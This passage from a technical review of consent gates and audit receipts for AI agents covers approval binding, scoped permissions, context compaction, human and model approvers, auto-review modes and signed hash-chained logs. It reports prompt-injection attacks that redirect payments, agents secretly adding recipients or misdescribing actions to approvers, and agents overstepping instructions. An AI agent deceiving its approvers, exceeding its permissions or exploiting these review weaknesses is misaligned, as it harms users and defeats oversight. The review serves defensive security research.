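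Jing then made the executor hash the file itself just before running it. This change alone raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3% across 31 cases of tampering after approval or misuse of an approval. In a separate test that ran the commands, two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy file before the change, and none of the seven ran after it.

Hashing the bytes didn't stop an approval from being used twice. A later version blocked 77.8% of attempts to replay an approval, which rose to 100% once each approval worked only once. A hash comparison would allow a second payment of $480 to Acme's real account because its bytes are identical to the first payment's. A single-use approval with no hash would allow one payment to any account. The hash and the single-use limit are both necessary, which agrees with the Tamarin result for ASU.

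The executor has to record that it has used an approval. Jing's design does not leave this to a later clean-up step, because if that step failed, the approval would become usable again without anyone noticing.

Testing, not design review, revealed all four implementation faults found in this work. The reusable approval had looked like an ordinary pass until a test tried to use it again. The study has a single author and used one test machine, and its main results count what the system permitted, not what ran. It also found that binding does not help when an attack disguises a dangerous command before the approval stage. Such attacks succeeded in 30.8% of cases with or without the stricter hash, until an operating-system sandbox reduced the rate to 7.7%.

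### Approving a range of calls

Asking users to approve every exact call, one use at a time, would interrupt them very often. Programs that use the Model Context Protocol often ask for much broader approval. The protocol requires the program hosting the agent to get consent before it uses a tool, but can't enforce this and doesn't define how to limit consent to particular arguments. Users therefore tend to see two choices, allowing the tool once or allowing it always. Someone who always allows a file search because the agent needs a price list has also allowed it to search their home directory later.

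Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose ConLeash, which offers choices about scope. When the agent wants to search a sales folder, the user can allow that file only or the whole folder. ConLeash describes each call by a *boundary* $\varphi = \langle l_i, l_o, \tau, E \rangle$, which records where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A new call $\varphi$ runs without a question if it fits inside a boundary $\varphi'$ that the user has already allowed:

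$$\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi' \iff (l_i \sqsubseteq l_i') \wedge (l_o \sqsubseteq l_o') \wedge (\tau \sqsubseteq \tau') \wedge (E \sqsubseteq E')$$

Here $\sqsubseteq$ means "no broader than". ConLeash allows a search of another file in the sales folder without a new approval, but asks the user again before a search of the home directory. It also asks when the closest rules disagree. Users can set prohibitions in advance, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients, and later approvals cannot override them.

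On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. A language model helps sort calls into these categories and ordinary code then makes the decision, so a call in the wrong category could get the wrong answer. In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it had a limited scope as when it covered the whole tool, and 15 preferred ConLeash.

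Approving a category of actions is clearly better than approving a whole tool, but the agent still fills in the details. That is reasonable for reading files in a folder, but for payments the boundary would have to name the exact account. Li and colleagues' formal model puts all public internet addresses in one class, and a rule that broad couldn't distinguish Acme from the attacker. Their email example does limit the recipient, so the design seems able to support boundaries that specific. They assume that agents are careless or overreaching and that the tools are not malicious.

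### How long an approval should last

A longer-lasting permission means fewer questions for the user, but it gives an attacker more opportunities to use it. ASU's reusable permissions are a cautious compromise. A user who approves a payment can tick a box to allow similar ones, and the gateway, not the agent, writes the terms. The account stays fixed, and only the amount (up to a limit) and short free text may vary. The permission covers one tool in one session, with a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time. In the default policy, five actions or $200 within ten minutes triggers a new question regardless of any permission.

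Kodathala and colleagues tested these reusable permissions with two simulated users against an attack that tried to extend one approval to a new recipient. The first user read the cards but sometimes missed a detail. Offering this user reusable permissions reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero, because the permission's terms excluded the new recipient and no second card appeared for the user to misread. The second user approved 30% of cards without reading them. For this user the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions. The error rates are assumptions, so the exact numbers mean little, but it makes sense that the first decision matters more when the permission is reusable.

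For Acme, this suggests an approval that fixes the account and lets the amount vary up to a limit while the supplier relationship is stable. The limit should be close to the amount of a normal invoice, because whoever writes the next email can choose any amount below it. Any change of account should require a new approval.

Expiry times and use limits don't help if the system loses what the user said. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, agent programs *compact* it by replacing the earlier messages with a model-written summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects systems that work out permissions from the user's request, in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. One of these systems, Progent, uses a model to turn the request into a policy that lists the allowed tools and the limits on their arguments. Progent normally writes one policy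 per session, and with that setup the agent finished a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. When Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, the agent finished the second task in 41.

Progent looks for the user's request in the most recent user message. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the program inserted the summary as a user message. A policy written from that message treats the whole summary as the user's own words, including any text that came from an attacker's email.

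They tested this with a case much like the invoice. A user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks about a notice from an attacker that lists a different account. The program compacts the conversation into a summary, and the user then asks the agent to pay the rent. The policy written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. With GPT-5.5 writing the policy, the rate was 59%. A policy written from the user's own messages never allowed that payment. When an agent acted on the summary's policy, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

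Better summaries wouldn't solve this. The summarising models almost always flagged an injected instruction that they kept, but they seldom flagged a false account number, because it looks like any other piece of data. Fei and colleagues prove a general limit. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system allows a payment when a legitimate source wrote the record containing the account number, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker wrote it. If the system sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote what, then

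$$p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the attacker copies the style of a real notice perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept forgeries as often as genuine notices.

The proposed solution gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the permission system reads the user's original messages. Trusted code tags these messages with a secret key as they arrive and copies them unchanged through each compaction. The permission system checks that every message is present and in order, so that a later cancellation can't be lost, and it blocks all tool calls if any check fails. In 40 attacked test sessions, seven attacks succeeded when the policy came from the summary. None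 succeeded with this permission system, even though the agent still read the summary. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

OpenAI's Codex reviewer uses a simpler version, which keeps the user's messages separate from the summary. Fei and colleagues copied that rule, and within a single program it gave the permission system the same text as their gate. The secret-key tags are needed when the messages pass through files that the agent can edit.

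The gate protects an account number the user has typed. In the Acme case, the user only asked the agent to pay an invoice and never typed an account number, so the limit on text-only systems applies to the email again. If the user later approved the number on a card, that approval has to stay in the gateway's own store, with its hash and expiry time. A line in the summary such as "the user approved Acme's account" is only text and could have come from the email.

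## Whether the approver can judge what is shown

An approval that covers exactly one call can still send money to an attacker if the approver accepts the wrong account. A consent gate is only as reliable as the decisions of the people and models who approve requests. Researchers have started to measure those decisions, and the results for people are fairly poor.

Some harmful requests look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the Acme case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file has an ordinary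 name. Sending it breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, to distinguish it from a *local* violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which is visible in the call itself.

### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total.

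- The *conventional* screen gives a short description of the action.
- The *action* screen adds the exact arguments of the call.
- The *log* screen also shows the user's original instructions and everything the agent has done, in time order.
- The *ledger* screen, which the paper proposes, contains the same facts as the log but joins the relevant steps into one statement just above the buttons.

For the auditor's file, the ledger records that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the approved auditor. It highlights the two events that support this so the reviewer can check them, but it doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the rules.

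| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

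Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points from the conventional screen to the log, and by another 8.3 from the log to the ledger. The second drop could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference is 7.9 points in the ledger's favour with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly stronger, because the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

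The ledger seemed to help most in long workflows, where a reviewer has the most history to piece together. In 12-step workflows, people approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of intermediate files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. These groups are small and overlap, so the pattern is only suggestive.

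Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although it showed them the facts they needed. They also refused 14% of the harmless ones. Half the requests in the study were harmful. If only 10 in 1,000 were harmful in ordinary use, and people behaved the same way, they would stop about eight harmful requests, approve two, and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Few users would put up with that for long, and they would probably start approving more of everything. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

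The statements on the ledger screen were all correct in the study, but in a real system, trusted software has to derive them from its records of what the agent did. In a separate test, the software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations, but only 51 of 80 cumulative violations when its records were incomplete. A reviewer who relies on a statement that leaves something out could approve a harmful request, and the study didn't measure how often people would notice the omission.

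The same software can also block actions without asking a person. This reduced the number of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 of 120 to 6, but it also kept four harmless runs from finishing, out of 104 that had finished without it. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend that the software decide the cases it can and send a person only the uncertain ones, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

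### Setting rules in advance

People might decide better if they set general rules before the agent starts, when no request is waiting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

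The group with rules had the lowest blocking rate, 20.1 points below the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8). The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

The main reason is that people mostly postponed the decision. The group's 35 members set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They faced 245 excessive actions in total, of which 148 (about 60%) went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

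Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The extra actions came from the agent, not an attacker, and users may have welcomed some of them. Yan counts any action outside the original request as excessive, which is a reasonable measure but can't distinguish real consent from carelessness. The result still gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts will make people more careful with the ones that remain.

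People do even worse when the agent is deceiving them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) put 303 participants through scenarios in which an attacker had taken over the agent they were working with. Only 8.6% perceived the attack, and in some scenarios experts in the field were more susceptible than other people. The study found that effective warnings interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

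### What products ask their users

Real products give their users less information than the better screens in these studies. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let users limit what the agent can reach, and 14 let them write policies, but none lets users label data as trusted or untrusted. Someone using one of these products to pay Acme would have no such label warning them that the account number came from a stranger's email.

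One request to reorganise code can trigger dozens of permission prompts, one for each file, command or network call. Wang and colleagues argue that users become "OK-button machines" and that the usual remedies are flawed. For example, after a user clicks "always allow", no product they reviewed has a principled way to narrow the agent's permissions again.

This decline in attention as requests pile up is usually called *approval fatigue*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and approval fatigue appears often in them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action; some reports involve both problems. The uninformative prompts showed a command but not what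 it would do to the user's files, as in Weng's shell examples.

The software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than the users did, and the model itself contributed to 168. One report can have several causes. The reports can't be used to measure how often approval works, because people rarely post about a harmful action that they refused. They are better evidence of how approval fails. Both kinds of failure made the approval step nearly useless before anyone clicked a button.

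### Developers' approval rates

Figures from companies that make coding agents are consistent with this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

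A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, since most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This is some evidence that they also review permission requests carefully, but a user may reject a plan because it would produce poor code, which is unrelated to safety.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

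The automated reviewer caught 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught six that it had missed. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to people. The testers worked in an artificial environment where the damage couldn't affect them. They also had no private knowledge of the project, which Wang and colleagues consider the main advantage of human approvers. Only the user knows which database matters or whether Acme really changed banks, and a model can't work out such facts if nobody has told it. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a model that reviews the agent.

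### Handing the decision to a model

Developers have moved towards automated approval anyway. In April 2026, OpenAI described Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, and when it needs to act outside, a second agent approves or denies the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed this approval, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, which left three questions for the user.

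Anthropic similarly released auto mode as a preview on 24 March and to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default in August. By November, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The review of 21 products found no deployed system that trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but that finding no longer describes deployed systems well.

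Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This figure measures convenience, since it shows that the reviewer seldom overrules users but not that the users were right. On artificial dangerous cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

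In an early test, Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

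That reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent or an attacker to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, but it also prevents the reviewer from tracing a value to its source. A payment reviewer with the same design would see the user's request to pay Acme and the account number the agent proposed, but not the email the number came from.

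In an independent test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the zero is mostly due to the models. In the same test, Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is better evidence that an automated approver can help. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

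### Who writes the description

Trusted rendering, where trusted code writes the card from the real call, makes a large difference to model approvers. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones designed to look slightly suspicious. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's own description, a trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the trusted card alone. With repeats, the models made 6,120 decisions.

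| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0% | 16% |
| Range across models | 0% | 0% to 39% |

In one request, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card. The description left out the extra recipient and gave no other sign of the problem, so no reviewer could have caught it from the description alone. The low catch rate is therefore evidence against letting the agent write the request, but only weak evidence of how well the models judge.

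Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, Kodathala and colleagues had put a placeholder in the body of many messages, which the trusted card displayed but the agent's description did not. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the approver gave the placeholder as the reason. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would be about 2%. The flaw can't explain the gain in security, because approvers shown the card would still have caught 92% of harmful requests if every refusal that mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss. A real card could also lead approvers to refuse harmless requests if it displayed technical details they didn't expect.

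Once the models had the card, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. People might behave differently, but the study used only simulated participants.

One simulated approver compared the whole card with the task. When the agent lied about what it was doing, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if this approver saw the agent's description and 3% if they saw the card. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. Attacks on this approver still succeeded 54% of the time with the card, but removing the explanation from the card reduced that to 5%. Real people presumably fall somewhere between the two. The simulations can't show where, so hiding the explanation by default seems sensible until someone tests it with users.

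### Asking less often

If approvers' attention runs out, a gate should require approval only for the decisions that need it. On the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway required an average of 0.75 approvals per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four task groups, and all the tasks finished. That is a tolerable number for someone paying invoices, but the test's simulated approvers never got tired, and AgentDojo tasks are much shorter than a day of coding.

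In another simulation, by Kodathala and colleagues, each approval prompt in a ten-task session made the approver more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Under their middle estimate of fatigue, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when approval was never required, 35% when it was required for every action, and 31% when it was required only for amounts and new payees. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from harmful actions that no longer needed approval, so the narrower policy worked very well for the actions it still covered. The fatigue rates are assumptions, and changing them changes which policy is best.

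An agent under an attacker's control can also wear the approver down with repeated requests. When the gateway had no limits, this worked every time against a simulated person who sometimes missed details. Limits on the number of requests and a lockout after repeated refusals reduced the success rate to between 45% and 60%. Even with fewer attempts, an attacker has a good chance of success if each decision is unreliable.

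Users can also be asked less often if they make their decision at the end of the task. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed them together. It interrupts the user only for things they can't undo, such as letting the agent read a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the file system, and with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them, but only after recognising them as harmful.

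This works for files because the user can see the actual changes and discard them. Payments are harder to handle this way. The program can hold Acme's payment until the end of the day and show it with the others, but the user still has to judge the account number before the money leaves.

### The attacker's account on an honest card

The better screens all work by letting the approver compare the action with something they already know. The models could compare the recipient on the card with the one in the user's request, and the volunteers could compare the auditor's file with the instruction to send only totals. If Acme is a new supplier, neither a person nor a model has anything to compare the account number with, even if the card is accurate.

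The results for model approvers suggest this. With the trusted card, they did worst when a value was changed in plain view, refusing 88% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues found that some models accepted the new value when it was plausible, as an unfamiliar account number for an unfamiliar supplier would be.

A more useful card would show that the account number came from an email that arrived this morning and that the user has never paid this account. The gateway could produce both statements from its own records. The card could then prompt the user to confirm the account number by phoning Acme, using a phone number from a signed contract rather than the email. This fits the finding by Li, Dai and colleagues that a good warning interrupts the work and is easy to check, though a phone call takes more effort than a click. A user in a hurry can still press "approve" without calling, and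 the gate could not detect this.

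## How a receipt of a crossing is made

If an agent pays the wrong account, the money may be gone before anyone notices. The user, the company that runs the agent and the bank may disagree about who approved what, and ordinary agent logs often don't contain enough information to settle it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could flag risky kinds of action but couldn't check them against what had happened earlier.

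### A receipt for Acme's account number

Suppose Acme's email gives an account number ending in 7731, and the user approves it on a card that the gateway sends to their phone. The receipt below uses an invented format, though published designs include most of its fields.

| Field | Value in this example | Later dispute it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the value | Hash of the full account number | Which account did the user approve? |
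| Source | This morning's email, sender not verified | Did the number come from the user, the ledger or a stranger? |
| Destination | The payee field of the payment tool | Did the approval cover a payment, or only quoting the number? |
| Permission used | Approval 52, one use, expires 09:15 | What let the value through, and had the agent already used it? |
| Policy version | Payments policy 14 | Which rules applied at the time? |
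| Hash of the display | Hash of the card | What did the gateway send to the phone? |
| Approver | The user's registered phone | Did a person or a model decide? |
| Decision | Approved | Did the approver accept or refuse? |
| Nonce | A number the gateway uses only once | Is this a new approval or a copy of an old one? |
| Times | Asked 09:04, approved 09:05, released 09:06 | Did the approval come before the payment? |
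| Hash of the previous entry | `3b1e` | Has anyone removed or reordered earlier entries? |
| Signature | Covers every field above | Who issued the receipt, and has anyone changed it since? |

The gateway has to fill in the source from its own record of the call that fetched the email. Otherwise the attacker could write "from the supplier ledger" in the message. In the study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a simple source check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

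The approver field needs similar care because models now review many requests. Kodathala and colleagues describe a Microsoft approval design that doesn't accept a language model's output as human approval. Shah and Kathrotia also propose recording whether ordinary code or a model performed each check, and how many times the agent has used an approval.

An auditor can use a hash to check a copy but can't recover the original from it, so the gateway has to keep the email, the card and the account number in a private store. In a dispute, the auditor can hash the stored card again and compare the result with the receipt. If the operator has lost the card, the auditor can't find out what it displayed.

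### Recording the reason for a decision

The policy version identifies the rules, but the auditor still has to trust that the gate applied them correctly. Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, proposed logging a proof of each access decision, which reduces the need for that trust. The proof is written in an *authorisation logic*, a formal language for stating who may allow what, and shows step by step how the policy permits the access.

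For the Acme payment, a proof might use these two statements, where "says" means that a party has asserted something:

$$\text{User says } \forall x\,\big((\text{Phone says payee}(x)) \to \text{mayPay}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{Phone says payee}(7731)$$

The first is the user's policy, which allows payment to any account that the phone confirms as a payee. The second is the approval. Together they imply

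$$\text{User says mayPay}(7731).$$

An auditor can check this step with a small program, without trusting the much larger gate that made the decision. The proof can also reveal a bad policy. If the policy let anyone with an Acme email address name the payee, the payment might still have a valid proof, but the auditor would see that the proof depended on an email address.

Vaughan and colleagues show that simplifying a proof can reveal which policy statements mattered to the decision. In their system, an untrusted program that passes type checking and uses the proper interface must obey the policy and produce useful proofs. This approach suits a gate whose decisions follow fixed rules. If a model classifies a payment as apparently safe, the log can include that classification as a premise, but there is no proof that it was correct.

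### What a signature, a chain and a checkpoint add

The gateway signs a receipt with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing any field, such as the account number, makes the check fail.

Some systems instead use an HMAC tag, which also reveals changes but is created and checked with the same secret key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an earlier gateway by Kodathala that puts such a tag in a QR code, so a user can forward a receipt as an image. In its tests, 94% of the codes survived handling such as screenshots and compression. But anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, so this kind of receipt is weak evidence in a dispute between the operator and the user. The later passkey design produces signatures that outsiders can check but not forge.

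A signature protects a single receipt. Someone could still delete the whole receipt, and all the others would remain valid. A *hash chain* makes this detectable by including each entry's predecessor in its hash. In the version that Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, use for agents, the link for entry $e_j$ is

$$\ell_j = H(e_j \,\|\, \ell_{j-1}),$$

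where $\ell_0$ is the hash of a signed opening record. Each link therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose the user approved the account ending in 7731, but the agent paid one ending in 2290. Someone at the company later changes the approval to 2290 so that the log looks consistent. The links below are made-up hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original link | Link recomputed after the change |
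| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The gate releases the total, $480 | `3b1e` | `3b1e` |
| 2. The user approves account 7731, later changed to 2290 | `90c4` | `d527` |
| 3. The agent pays account 2290 | `6fa8` | `18be` |

If the person changes only the text of entry 2, the log still contains `90c4` but the new text gives `d527`. An auditor who recomputes the links finds the first mismatch at entry 2. A more careful forger would also replace the links for entries 2 and 3, making the chain consistent again.

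Signing the last link stops a forger who doesn't have the key, but a company that holds the key can still forge the chain. TYPO3's *Audit evidence*, the documentation for a web publishing system's audit log, describes the same limit. TYPO3's log resists tampering by someone who can edit the database, but anyone with the master key can recompute the chain.

A *checkpoint* addresses this by giving the latest link to another party. If the user's accountant received `6fa8` at the end of the day, the company can't later present a chain that ends in `18be`. The accountant doesn't need to see the invoices. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting such hashes on a blockchain while the sensitive records stay private. This can show that a record existed and hasn't changed since.

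The checkpoint shows that something changed but not which entry, unless the accountant also has earlier links or a copy of the log. It doesn't protect entries added after it, so the company could drop those without anyone noticing. If the company gives the user and the accountant different chains, they will find out only if they compare the chains.

### Making sure the action has an entry

None of this helps if the payment never enters the log. Keita and Homan address this in their definition of *agent nonrepudiation*, which extends their proposal for verifying researchers' computations. Let $D$ be a rule that selects the actions that need an entry, such as payments. These are the *designated* actions. A system provides agent nonrepudiation for $D$ if, for every action $x_k$ that an agent performs with $D(x_k)=1$, the record has an entry $e_k$ that binds together:

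- the *identity* $\alpha_k$ of the agent that performed the action
- its *content* $(\iota_k, \omega_k)$, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- its *position* in the order of the session.

After the session, no one, including the agent and its operator, should be able to deny or change any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

The definition also requires completeness. Keita and Homan call a record complete *by construction* if no designated action can take effect before the system has committed its entry. Telling the agent to keep a log isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause an entry to be skipped. Their system, K-Veritas, records actions at the point where the agent calls its tools. A separate service signs the start and end of the chain and receives only hashes. They acknowledge that a compromised operating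 system could still give the recorder false information.

If $D$ covers only tool calls, the log will include the payment but not the step that put the untrusted text of Acme's email into the privileged prompt. The definition also covers only actions that the agent performed, so it doesn't require an entry for a refused request, which the system would have to record separately.

The definition includes outputs, but an entry written before the payment can't contain the bank's reply. A system could write one entry before the payment and another after it. If the second is missing, an auditor at least knows that the agent was about to pay.

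### Who should sign

The gate is the obvious signer because it handles the whole crossing. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies what such a gate must do, without building one. AARM requires a signed receipt for every action, including refused ones, with these fields:

- the action, its parameters and its time
- the session and the context gathered so far
- the identities of the user, service and agent, and their privileges
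- the decision, the policy that matched and the reason
- any approval, with the approver's identity, decision and time
- any deferral, and how it ended
- the outcome, including errors
- a signature that others can check offline.

This covers most of the Acme receipt, but AARM doesn't require a hash of the card, a policy version, or a chain linking the receipts. Errico recommends a hash chain for the session context and lists chained storage of receipts as a direction for research. A system could therefore meet the specification and still let someone delete a receipt without leaving a broken link.

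The larger weakness is that the operator usually runs the gate. A dishonest operator could have the gate sign a false receipt at the moment of payment, and a chain would then preserve it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, makes it harder for an agent to sign a false receipt by keeping the agent's signing key in a separate kernel. To deny a signed action, the agent's owner has to claim that somebody compromised the kernel. But whoever controls the kernel can still sign a false receipt.

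If the approver's own device signs, the operator can't invent an approval. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) gives a simple proof of this. A record contains an event $E$, a person's decision $D_h$ and the signature

$$\sigma_h = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{canon}(E) \,\|\, \text{canon}(D_h)\big),$$

where $sk$ is the person's private key and canon writes each part in a standard form. Replacing "refuse" with "approve" changes the signed message, so the old signature no longer matches. Anyone who could produce a matching one without the key would have broken the signature scheme.

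The person who holds the key can still sign a second, contradictory decision. Someone else has to supply the times and positions of the two decisions to establish which came first. The device also can't detect whether the payment ran. Its signature can't show that the person understood the payment, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an open problem.

The bank can confirm what arrived. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the service receiving an agent's call should sign the receipt, because it handled the call and the agent's operator doesn't control it. This produces an *independent record*, one written by a party that the audited agent and its operators cannot control. In his protocol, Sello, the bank would record the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response. It would encrypt these details for the user, sign the encrypted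 receipt and publish it in a public log. Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log, so its operator can't rewrite it unnoticed.

Sello uses the log's clock to decide whether a signing key was still valid. Someone who stole the bank's key could put any time in a receipt but couldn't backdate the log's entry for it. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it to the log, so speed is unlikely to stop anyone from using Sello.

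| Signer | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm | Who could sign falsely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | The source, the card sent, the approval received and the call released | What the bank did with the call | The operator |
| Approver's device | The decision signed with the user's key | Whether the payment ran | Anyone who can use the key |
| Receiving service | The call that arrived and its result | Where the account number came from, or who approved it | The service |

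The best evidence would combine all three. If the phone and the bank hash the same standard form of the payment, an auditor can compare the hashes to detect whether the payment changed after approval. Without a standard form, the hashes could differ even for the same payment.

Figuera acknowledges that Sello has serious practical limits. No services had adopted it when he wrote, and services have little reason to. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. The log might also withhold some of a user's receipts, and the ones it returned would still pass every check. For a crossing into the privileged prompt, there may be no outside service to sign the receipt, unless another company hosts the model and agrees to sign.

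### Signing before the agent starts

The receipts so far describe a crossing or an action. A user can also sign a receipt before the agent starts, stating what the agent may do. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) calls this a *delegation receipt*. It contains the allowed and forbidden operations, a time window, a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent, and prohibitions that the operator can't override.

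The operator presents its instructions and the proposed limits to the user. The user reviews and signs them, possibly with a passkey or a hardware key, and someone submits the receipt to an append-only log. The agent may not act until the log has returned a time and a proof that the receipt is in the log. Before each action, the agent checks the signature, the time and the limits, and compares the operator's current instructions with the hash. The protocol also requires a log entry for every refusal, because an unusual pattern of refusals can be an early sign of prompt injection.

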